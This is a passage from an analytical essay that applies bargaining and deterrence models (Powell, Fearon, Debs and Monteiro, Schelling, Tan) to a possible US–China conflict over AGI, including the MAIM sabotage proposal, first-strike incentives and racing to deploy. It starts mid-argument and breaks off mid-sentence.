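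Both views are reasonable because whether a state would attack depends heavily on how likely it thinks a decisive shift is. Suppose again that B gets half the stake while power is balanced and a tenth if A gains an overwhelming advantage. B can try a raid that either stops A's program for good or has no effect on it. The raid may set off a nuclear war whether or not it works. The table gives the highest chance of nuclear war that B would accept, first if such a war would leave it with nothing, and then if B would lose five times the stake.

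| Chance that A gains the advantage | Chance that the raid works | Highest acceptable risk if war leaves B with nothing | Highest acceptable risk if war costs B five times the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 67% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 29% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 50% | 14% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 0.2% |

A government that thinks defeat is certain may accept a large risk, even for a raid that will probably fail. If it weighs the human toll of nuclear war more realistically, as in the last column, it will accept much less. Even so, a risk of almost 4 percent would be alarming, and a leader sure that the alternative was permanent subjection might take it. Burdette and Demelash similarly expect leaders to consider force if they foresee a decisive, irreversible shift and think they can prevent it without a general war.

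The superpowers could also attack each other's AI programs in a war that started over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Mueller notes that if the United States and China fought over Taiwan, either might strike the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. Some arguments against a preventive attack would then no longer apply, because the two countries would already be at war.

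### When everyone agrees that AGI is decisive

Mueller argues that the true speed and power of AI matter less than what leaders believe about them. If Chinese leaders think AGI could disarm a nuclear state, they have the same reason to attack even if Fearon is right that it could not.

Disbelief in superintelligence may be preventing conflict over AI for now. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. The same disbelief may lead them to neglect the risk of losing control of AI, which is a reason not to encourage it. It may also be temporary. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that at least one government already takes the race seriously. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming more important in Beijing's AI policy but is not the overriding goal that it is in Silicon Valley.

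More shared knowledge could therefore make an attack more likely, even when the governments have no secrets from each other. In the table, B is willing to accept three to ten times as much risk when the chance of a decisive shift rises from 30 to 100 percent.

Disagreement about whether AGI will be decisive can make an attack less likely. If American leaders think it will be and Chinese leaders do not, China has little reason to attack an American program that is ahead. The United States might still attack a Chinese program that was catching up.

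Clark describes a trap for people who advise governments. If they explain how powerful AI may become, they may give leaders a reason to attack, but if they keep quiet, leaders will be unprepared. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential while it is ahead and its rival is worried. He admits that the government has fairly little influence over how AGI is described, since AI companies attract investment by making large promises. Modest claims would also help only as long as the evidence supported them. If AI began to transform warfare, Chinese officials could see this for themselves, and earlier American reassurances might look like deception.

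### Planning to stop China

Some American analysts want the government to decide in advance what it would do if China were about to win the race to AGI. Jacob Stokes's CNAS report recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how they would try to keep China from building AGI. It also advises preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

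At an online event, Stokes said American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centers. Conventional bombs could destroy such buildings, but Stokes warned that using them would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries.

An exercise might show officials how hard it would be to decide whether to attack. The report divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. The case for attacking to prevent a monopoly is strongest when a rival is on the verge of AGI. But the report cautions that the phases may be hard to tell apart, so officials might not know that China was close until it had already succeeded, or they might attack a program that was still years away from AGI.

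Such planning is itself risky. If Chinese leaders learned that the United States was considering strikes, they would have more reason to think conflict was inevitable, and that belief is one of the four variables that make an attack more likely. The report tries to balance the two dangers by also recommending talks with China about AGI. These talks have some prospect of happening, since the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion.

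### How a state could avert an attack

Mueller sorts the ways to discourage an attack into denial, punishment and inducement. Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by hiding facilities, defending them or spreading the work across many sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favors making the AI industry more resilient in this way. But a state must pay for most of this protection up front, and the attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. An attack that costs very little may also be worth trying even if it will probably fail.

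Punishment means threatening to retaliate. Threatening equal damage to the attacker's AI industry may not be enough, because a country losing the race might be glad to see both programs destroyed. The victim would have to threaten something worse. Nuclear weapons probably deter a large missile attack on either country's data centers, but nobody would expect a nuclear response to a corrupted training run. The victim of such a limited attack may not be able to prove who was responsible, so Mueller considers it clearly worthwhile to get better at tracing cyberattacks. A clear red line can make a threat more credible, but it also shows the attacker how far it can safely go.

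Inducement means making peace more attractive. Threats work poorly on a government that expects to be ruined if it does nothing, and Mueller compares the position China might face to Japan's in 1941, when desperation led to a disastrous war. The United States could offer joint development or access to technology, or open its programs to inspection. It could even leave its AI facilities exposed to attack, so that China could punish it for misusing them. This would conflict with denial, which requires protecting those facilities.

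Rewards also depend on promises. Mueller thinks rewards work best when the benefits continue over time and stop if the other side misbehaves. China could be sure of future benefits only if it could still make the United States regret withholding them, and a decisive American advantage would take away that ability. The two countries may find it easier to cooperate against a danger that threatens both. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks such as misuse and loss of control to a game-theory model of the race, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation to stop AGI from spreading. Each country would then have its own reason to hold back, even if it did not trust the other's promises.

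## When the power shift is a choice the rival can see

In the models so far, A grows stronger whatever it does, and B can only fight or accept its decline. But building advanced AI is a choice. If B can see A building it and would rather attack than let A finish, A may decide not to build it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro worked out this argument for weapons programs in *Known Unknowns* (2014). It is the strongest objection to the idea that fully informed states might fight over AI, because states in their model do not fight preventive wars when they can see each other's investments.

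Debs and Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make, such as nuclear weapons programs.

### Deterring the investment

In their model, A first decides whether to invest in a program that will make it stronger in the next round. B then gets some indication of what A has done, and either attacks or offers A a share of the stake. If B attacks, A fights at its old strength. If B doesn't attack and A has invested, A is stronger the next time they bargain.

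Suppose B sees everything and the numbers are the same as before. Both states are patient, they start with even chances, war destroys a fifth of the stake, and the program would raise A's chance of winning to 0.9. Suppose also that the program costs A the equivalent of 0.05 of the stake per round. If A doesn't build, B offers it 0.40 and keeps 0.60. If A builds and B lets it finish, A can insist on 0.72, which leaves B with 0.28. B can get 0.40 by attacking before the program is finished, so it would attack. A would then get 0.40 from the war and would have wasted 0.05 on the program. A can foresee this, so it doesn't build.

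B's threat is credible when D(1 − d) > d, which is also Powell's condition for war between patient states. Here the same condition leads to peace, because A can avoid the war by giving up the program.

| Rise in A's chance (D) | A's gain per round, before costs | Would A like to build? | Would B attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | No | No | No program |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | Yes | No | A builds and B concedes more |
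| 0.4 | 0.32 | Yes | Yes | A does not build |

B loses whatever A gains from the program. A more decisive program therefore tempts A more, but it also gives B more reason to attack, and once D passes 0.25, A has to give the program up. A state can make a modest increase in its power without being attacked, but not a decisive one, unless the attacker would lose a great deal in the war. This exception probably explains why the Soviet Union could keep working on a bomb after 1945 even though American leaders knew it would eventually succeed.

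Neither state has to trust a promise in this arrangement. A could start building in any later round, but B could attack in that same round, before A became stronger. A also has to believe that B will leave it alone if A doesn't build, and it can, because with full information A knows that B gets 0.60 from peace and only 0.40 from war.

### Secret programs and the invasion of Iraq

Suppose that B detects only some programs, though it never mistakes an innocent state for a guilty one. If B attacks only when it has evidence, A gets 0.35 when B catches it, 0.67 when B doesn't, and 0.40 if it doesn't build. A will therefore build unless B would catch it at least 84 percent of the time.

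B knows this, so finding nothing does not fully reassure it. By attacking, B gains 0.12 a round if A is secretly building and loses 0.20 if A is not. B therefore does better to attack without evidence when it thinks the chance that A is building is above 62.5 percent. If war would destroy only a twentieth of the stake, the threshold falls to about 13 percent.

If A always cheated, B would always attack. If A never cheated, B would have no reason to attack without evidence, so A would be tempted to cheat. In equilibrium, A cheats just often enough to leave B indifferent between attacking and waiting. When war destroys a fifth of the stake, 37.5 percent of B's attacks without evidence hit a state that was building nothing. When war destroys a twentieth, 87 percent do. Debs and Monteiro conclude more generally that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to strike a state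 that is not arming.

A secret program is private information, so these mistaken wars fall outside the complete-information case. In Debs and Monteiro's account, the inability to make binding promises gives B a reason to fear the program, but war also requires uncertainty about whether the program exists.

Their main example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. American officials suspected that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 after four years away and found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had argued that an absence of evidence was not evidence of absence. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

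Rumsfeld was only partly right. Suppose the Americans had started with an even chance that Iraq had a program, and that inspectors would miss half of such programs. Finding nothing should have lowered the chance to one in three. But a government that expected an easy victory might still attack over a one-in-three chance, and the United States had beaten the Iraqi army easily in 1991.

The example fits the model, but it does not show that fear of a secret program was the main cause of the war. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials wanted it for other reasons. The policy also gave Iraq little assurance that disarming would keep it safe. And the war cost far more than its planners expected, so the low threshold for attacking may have come from underestimating the cost.

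### How well AI fits the model

Companies make most of the decisions about what AI to build. In the model, A bears the whole loss from a war that its program provokes, but a company would bear only a small part. A threat against the United States therefore works only if the government is willing and able to restrain American companies. Delaney expects the government to take a more active role if China starts attacking AI projects, but by then the threat would already have failed to deter the companies. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled than the American one, which could make it easier to deter.

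Commercial development does make AI easier to see. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who wrote another chapter of that collection, expect breakthroughs to become public quickly because companies profit from announcing them. But they warn that states could use visible commercial work as cover for military work. They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and commercial work are so alike that nobody can check compliance without learning a rival's secrets. Aircraft and ships are easier to limit because military ones look different from civilian ones. So B may see every data center A builds without knowing which ones threaten it.

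Civilian profits also make a state less willing to give up AI than a weapon. Suppose B relies on raids that stop A's program if they work and otherwise do nothing. If AI is useful to A only for bargaining, A will give it up when B has at least an 84 percent chance of detecting and stopping the program. If AI also brings A civilian profits worth 0.30 of the stake per round, that threshold rises to 92 percent. If B detects nine programs in ten and nine in ten of its raids succeed, it would stop 81 percent of programs, too few in either case.

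Some of the shift in power may also come from ideas that spread whatever A decides. A better training method might leak to every laboratory and still help A most, because A has the most chips. Suppose such methods will raise A's chance of winning by 0.3 even if A builds nothing new, and more data centers would add another 0.1. If the 0.3 gain is enough to make B attack, A has no reason to hold back on data centers. If instead the methods add 0.1 and the data centers would add 0.3, B can accept the smaller gain and deter the larger one by threatening to attack. Spreading ideas can also help B catch up, which makes the whole shift smaller. Deterrence works best when most of A's advantage depends on large projects that B can see A building.

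### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang turned much the same logic into a policy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Rival states watch each other's AI projects and sabotage any bid for dominance, beginning with covert interference in training runs and moving on, if necessary, to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and power supplies, and wider hostilities. Because each state expects this, none makes a bid.

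The proposers think states would behave roughly this way anyway, and want to make the result more stable. Their proposed measures include discussing in advance what would provoke sabotage, building data centers far from cities, leaving the data centers open to attack, and allowing inspections.

Unlike mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff its name recalls, MAIM does not depend on each side being able to retaliate after any attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program and calls this preemption, though bargaining theorists would call it preventive attack.

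Delaney's estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that such a system will emerge. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would set American AI back by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did so, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a visible program and a credible threat would make the sabotage unnecessary, because the United States would hold back first.

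### Would the threat be believed?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Mueller, doubt that either country could hit enough targets. They also object that a state loses about as much by halting its program voluntarily as by having a rival destroy it. In the example above, A loses only the 0.05 it has already spent if it is attacked, so it will go ahead with its program unless the attack is very likely to work.

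Sabotage may not be enough to stop a rival's AI project. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but only slowed them down. Unlike Stuxnet, the war games were simulations, so they are weak evidence about real attacks.

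Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, that most laboratories have poor security, and that rivals could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take money and time away from research. A state that took these precautions while refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. They conclude that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced anyway. This is a good case for using sabotage to slow a rival, but a state that expects only a delay may still decide to build.

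B could deter A by threatening to do more than stop the program. If B detects 90 percent of programs but its raids work only half the time, A will build. If B could also impose a loss of 0.2 a round whenever it caught A, A would do better not to build. But A can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

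### When to attack

AI improves in small steps, so its progress is harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could keep advancing a little at a time without ever giving its rival a clear reason to strike. MIRI adds that developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do, and that its abilities can grow after training as people find better ways to use it.

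The running example shows why small steps are a problem. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in four steps of 0.1. B will get 0.28 a round if it lets A finish. Fighting would get B 0.40 at the start, 0.32 after one step and 0.24 after two, so after two steps it would rather give in. B therefore has to attack early, when it has the least evidence of where the steps are leading. If A knows that B will wait for proof, B's threat to attack will not deter it.

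Hendrycks and Khoja propose a specific line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act, but David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague line can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down. But an attack on a power grid is obvious once it happens, whereas a laboratory could hand its research over to AI gradually.

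### Would states know what they were seeing?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter just as much. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had needed much less computing power than rival American models. The United States might also make the opposite mistake and see a race to superintelligence when China is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service.

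Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. A spy who finds out how advanced a rival's AI is may also learn how to catch up, so the rival has good reason to keep spies out even if it is building nothing dangerous.

These errors are more likely to lead to an attack when B gives up little by sabotaging A's program. If B can reliably stop the program by giving up 0.01 a round, it benefits from sabotage once it sees just over a 3 percent chance that the program will cause the large shift. Building data centers far from cities and leaving them unprotected makes the threat of sabotage more credible, but it also makes it easier to attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspections to reduce the danger and argue that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state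 needs to see a rival's project before it can credibly threaten to sabotage it for crossing a line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states could start with ordinary spying and add inspections later. That could work if the early spying were good enough to avoid a serious mistake.

Mazarr worries that MAIM would lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he points out that nuclear deterrence rests on neither side being able to win by striking first, while MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first. He would rather have the two countries pledge not to attack each other's AI, improve their intelligence gathering, and make their AI industries harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller also favor resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor intelligence gathering and sudden breakthroughs would make a race dangerous even without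 MAIM.

Much of this disagreement is about D. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country dominate the other. If he is right, there is little to deter, and resilience protects both countries from needless attacks. But if a program could raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, resilience would let A build it.

### What observation can and cannot remove

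Perfect observation would prevent mistaken wars like the one in Iraq. It would also deter states from building in secret, if the threat of attack was credible. It would help less if A could turn a permitted system into a decisive one before B had time to act. For example, a data center can serve customers one day and run automated AI research the next. MIRI therefore suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. This would give B more time, but A would have to give up more civilian benefits.

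Observation also does not give a government control over its companies. Suppose China could see every American training run and knew that Washington would not stop them. China's threats would not change what the companies built. China would then be in B's position in Powell's model, facing a shift in power that it could prevent only by attacking. The two governments could go to war even though neither was hiding anything from the other.

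## First-strike advantage and the reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A preventive attack makes sense only if a rival is growing stronger. But two states may also fight when neither is growing stronger, if attacking first improves the chance of winning. Political scientists call an attack preemptive when its purpose is to gain that advantage or deny it to the rival. Israel's raid on Osirak was preventive because Iraq did not yet have a bomb, whereas an attack on missiles that an enemy was preparing to launch would be preemptive.

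In the preventive case, usually only the declining state wants to attack. With a first-strike advantage, both states may want to attack at the same moment for the same reason, and each knows this about the other.

### The burglar downstairs

The economist Thomas Schelling took up this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). The chapter begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

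Such fears seem likely to reinforce each other until one side attacks. Schelling asked whether this could happen between two rational players. He gave each side a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Both sides therefore prefer peace. He then added a chance, known to both, that each side would attack through madness or by mistake, even though it shouldn't.

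If that chance is 20 percent on each side, holding fire is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.40, so neither chooses to attack. If it is 80 percent, holding fire is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.10, so both attack. The better choice changes at 50 percent. Below that point, fear of the other side's fear doesn't make war more likely, because each side can see that the other has no good reason to attack. Above it, war is certain even if only one side is that unreliable, because the other side attacks in self-defense, and the unreliable side foresees this and attacks too.

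Calculating players do not slide gradually into war, but Schelling found that a gradual spiral is possible if people shoot out of nervousness or rely on imperfect warning systems. A warning system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and with the same equipment, reducing one error increases the other. When the danger of attack rises, a sensible government demands less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival is then in more danger, so it also demands less evidence. Even if the two governments know everything about each other's weapons and aims, they can't be sure whether an attack is under way.

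### When no division is safe

Powell, building on Fearon, added a first-strike advantage to the bargaining model. Suppose A wins with probability p if both states attack at once, with p + f if A attacks first, and with p − f if B does. A will leave B alone only if A's share of the stake is at least (p + f)(1 − d). B will leave A alone only if B's share is at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). Together these shares come to (1 + 2f)(1 − d). No division can satisfy both states if this is more than 1, which happens when

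2f(1 − d) > d.

The threshold does not depend on which state is stronger, because p has dropped out. With d = 0.2, it is f = 0.125. The table also uses p = 0.5. Its last column gives the chance of an enemy attack above which a state would rather attack than wait, if the two states have split the stake evenly.

| First-strike advantage (f) | Each state expects from attacking first | Shares for A that are safe from attack | Chance of enemy attack that makes attacking better than waiting |
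|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 | None |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.44 to 0.56 | Above 60% |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.52 | Above 20% |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.50 only | Any chance at all |
| 0.15 | 0.52 | None | Attacking is better even at zero |

In the last row, both states would still rather split the stake evenly than fight, because war is worth only 0.40 to each if they are equally likely to strike first. But each could get 0.52 by surprising the other, and neither can commit to not doing so.

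Below the threshold, the expectation of war can still be self-fulfilling. At f = 0.10, a state that is sure its rival will attack gets 0.40 by attacking at the same time and 0.32 by waiting, so if each state is sure the other will attack, both will attack.

The more destructive war is, the larger the first-strike advantage f must be to cause war. If war destroys a twentieth of the stake, f need only exceed about 0.026. If war destroys half, f would have to exceed 0.5, which is impossible when the two sides start out even. As with preventive war, this limit assumes that war does the same damage however it starts. But if surprise let the attacker disarm its rival and win with only a tenth of the stake destroyed, each side would want 0.90 of the stake in return for not attacking.

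### What a state gives up by holding its fire

Powell showed that this is another case of shifting power. Suppose f = 0.15 and it is B's turn to attack or keep talking. If B attacks, A can get only 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 of the stake per round. If B keeps talking, A has the next chance to attack first, which is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. Talking therefore raises the share A can secure by 0.24, while peace saves only 0.20. The inefficiency condition holds even though neither state has built anything or grown. At f = 0.10, the shift is only 0.16, so peace is possible.

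In effect, 2f replaces D, the rise in A's chance of winning. Patience matters less than it does in preventive war, because a round in a crisis may last only hours or days, and few governments value tomorrow much less than today. Even with a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the threshold for f rises only from 0.125 to about 0.14.

First-strike advantages this large are probably rare. In July 1914 European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had been at peace for years with much the same armies and railways. If the advantage alone had made every settlement unsafe, they would have fought sooner. A smaller advantage can still be dangerous because it leaves less room for error. When f rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the two states can still divide the stake safely, but a suspected one-in-four chance of attack, which was too low to start a war before, is now high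 enough.

### Striking first

AI could increase the first-strike advantage if armed forces came to depend on a small number of data centers. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares clusters of data centers to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. An attacker could also attack them through computer networks, satellites or suppliers, or by stirring up local opposition to the power and water projects that serve them.

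How much this adds to f depends on what the data centers do. If they run the systems that find targets and direct drones, a state that loses them may lose the next battle. If they are only training a future model, losing them makes little difference to a war fought this month, and the motive for attacking them is preventive. The same data center can do both, so the victim may not know which motive the attacker had.

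Mazarr's doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons is less reassuring here. Stopping a national program might require hitting that many targets, but an attacker who wants an edge in the first week of a war needs to disable only the sites its enemy's forces are using. Armed forces can reduce this danger by keeping copies of their models in many places, including on smaller computers near the front.

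Cyberattacks create a different kind of first-strike advantage. A state that has secretly broken into its rival's networks may lose its access at any time, so in a crisis it has a reason to use it early. This advantage depends on secrecy, because a rival that knew how the state could get in would fix the vulnerability. Full disclosure would remove much of the first-strike advantage in cyberspace, though the state has a strong reason to keep its access secret. Disclosure would not reduce the advantage of striking first at a few large data centers, because everyone already knows where they are.

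The most dangerous target is the command system for nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could very quickly disable command systems and nuclear weapons themselves. Fearon doubts that this would amount to a disarming strike. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might still make states quick to fire in a crisis. They also worry about leaders having to decide quickly while huge amounts of AI-generated data arrive.

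AI might help by analyzing warning data better and so reducing both kinds of error. But Schelling cautioned that better warning systems do not always make the two sides safer, because each side may adjust its new system in a way that produces more false alarms than before.

Schelling also mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on how a mischievous third party might provoke two rivals into war with an act that each could blame on the other. A cyberattack on a data center would suit this purpose well because it is hard to trace.

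*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies a more general version, in which an agent that wants to survive as long as possible has found one rival but can't know who else is there. It can strike, cooperate or do neither. In one example, the rival is certain to keep attacking. Over a short period, the agent can expect to survive 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Even here, striking is sure to be the better choice only if the agent puts the chance that some unseen party will act at 44.5 percent or less. Over two hundred steps, that limit falls to 3.9 percent.

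Above the limit, whether striking is right depends on what the agent believes unseen parties would do. They might punish an attacker or help a victim. The result does not cover an agent that knows every other course would destroy it, or cases of complete information, where everybody knows who the players are. The United States and China are fairly close to complete information in this sense, since each knows of the other and of most states that could intervene. Still, a government that considers only its main rival's response will probably overestimate what it can gain by striking first.

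### Deploying first

A state can also gain, without attacking anyone, by being the first to use a powerful AI system. This advantage is connected to the advantage of striking first, because, as *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out, a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to prevent the attack.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race between two players to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost. If the system turns out to be safe, the first player takes a prize and the second gets little or nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophic loss. The system is more likely to be safe if the first player has spent longer on safety research.

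Suppose deploying a system lowers a player's payoff by 1, the prize is worth 3, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would lower each player's payoff by 10. The first player to deploy expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −0.6, and the other expects −0.2 × 10 = −2. If neither deployed, each would get 0, which is better for both. But a player who expects to be second if it waits will deploy, because losing 0.6 is better than losing 2.

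If each player would instead lose 100 in a disaster, the first player expects −18.6 and the second −20, so deploying is still better by 1.4. Both totals include the loss from a disaster, so it cancels out when a player compares them. In this example, players race to deploy once the prize is worth more than 1.25, however large the loss would be. A player with no rival would wait until the prize was worth 3.75 if the loss were 10, and 26.25 if it were 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible loss grows.

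This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as something a player can't deter. If there is some chance that the rival will hold back, the size of the disaster matters again. When a disaster means a loss of 10, a player should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 30 percent likely to deploy. When the loss is 100, that threshold rises to 93 percent. The size of the disaster also matters if the rival would deploy later with a safer system. If that system had a 90 percent chance of being safe and a disaster meant a loss of 100, a player would lose 10 on average by waiting and 18.6 by deploying.

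Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war is a stronger deterrent. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players have not yet begun to race, and cooperation becomes stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The models differ mainly in whether a player's restraint can affect what its rival does.

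Tan's assumption has a reasonable defense. Suppose both players know that the prize will keep growing until deploying is worthwhile even without a rival. Each would then like to deploy just before the other. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, back to the point where the prize is barely large enough to justify deploying. As in Powell's model, a player that waits gives its rival the chance to go first. To avoid this, each player would need to see the other's preparations in time to respond, or make a binding promise to wait.

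Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both players are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time for safety research. But near the end, a player that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, since the winner would still take everything. That seems too strong, because a disaster that frightened both governments could make each more confident that the other would hold back, and in the example that confidence is enough to change what they do.

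A player may also deploy early because it thinks its own system is safer. Suppose it gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 10, going first reduces its expected loss by 1. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. The worse the possible disaster, the stronger this motive becomes. Tan notes that leaders of several AI companies have justified their work in roughly this way. But two fully informed rivals could not both think their own system was safer, because they would agree on which one was.

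### Making it safer to wait

A state can make war less likely by reducing its ability to surprise its rival, if the rival can see it do so. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. A rich state may similarly benefit from paying for its rival's warning system. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), Schelling stresses that such cooperation is part of sound military policy, not a renunciation of it.

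Some useful promises are hard to check. Two states might agree to wait for more evidence before responding to an alarm, but neither can observe how much evidence the other will demand in an emergency. Schelling therefore prefers changes the other side can see, such as forces badly suited to surprise attack.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a comparable aim for AI. States could seek guarantees that a rival's AI work won't undermine their nuclear deterrents, even if the overall balance of power changes. In the bargaining model, this would mean limiting f while letting p change. States might accept this more readily than a freeze on AI, but the guarantees would have to cover the military uses that governments are least willing to reveal.

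The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published at RAND in April 2026, depends less on a rival's cooperation. It is inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win or slow the race.

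The bargaining model supports the emphasis on resilience. If both states start with f = 0.15, no division is safe. Suppose A then spreads out and protects its data centers, so that attacking first adds only 0.05 to B's chance of winning. B now expects 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 from attacking, while A still expects 0.52. The sum is 0.96, which is less than 1, so a safe division exists, and A has made it possible without any action by B.

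But the even split is still not safe. Because A can surprise B, A must have at least 0.52 of the stake, so B has to concede the extra 0.02. If B also protected its data centers, any share for A from 0.44 to 0.56 would be safe. As with Schelling's padlock, the United States would benefit if China's AI industry were hard to attack too, though helping China make it so would be politically difficult.

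The other half of the strategy could work against the first. A tool that protects American forces from Chinese AI may reduce f, but if it works by disabling Chinese systems, it could also be useful in a surprise attack. Chinese officials might not be able to tell whether a given tool works this way.

Resilience also does little about a lasting shift in power, so the rival still has a reason to attack preventively. It is therefore most useful if AI favors whoever strikes first but does not soon give one side permanent superiority.

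Preparation could reduce the danger of a rush to deploy first if it let the losing side keep something. In the example where a disaster causes a loss of 10, Tan's formula implies that the players would no longer deploy too early if the second to deploy could count on 40 percent of the prize. If the loss were 100, that share would have to be nearly 49 percent. Tan would secure the share through an agreement that the winner would have to honor. A country that could still defend itself and run its economy after its rival deployed AGI would keep its share without relying on a promise. It is unclear whether any amount of preparation could achieve this against a superintelligence.

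Another RAND paper argues that if harmful AI incidents become common, the ability to manage them could be a source of national advantage. A state might then pay for resilience even if it had no interest in reassuring its rival, which would still lower f.

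## Arming and racing as the cost of peace without commitment

Protecting data centers against surprise attack costs money for as long as the rivalry lasts. The models so far leave out such costs and assume that war destroys part of the stake while peace costs nothing. If states must also spend money during peace, the inability to make binding promises harms both of them even if they never fight. Two rivals with equal armies would still be equally matched if both halved them, and each would have more money for other things. But a state that cut its army because its rival promised to do the same would be in danger if the rival broke the promise, so both keep spending to match each other.

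### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell shows that this expense can itself cause a war. Suppose A and B each hold half the stake, are equally likely to win a war, and must each spend m per round on arms to deter the other. Peace is then worth 0.5 − m to each. With d = 0.2 as before, war is still worth 0.4 to each, because the winner has no rival left to deter and can stop arming. Both would therefore rather fight if m exceeds 0.1.

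If m is 0.12 in this example, peace leaves only 0.76 for the two states to share, and each wants at least 0.40, so no division of the stake would satisfy both. Both would prefer a settlement in which they spend less, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. This problem arises even though neither state is growing stronger and neither gains by surprise.

For very patient states, Powell's general condition for war is

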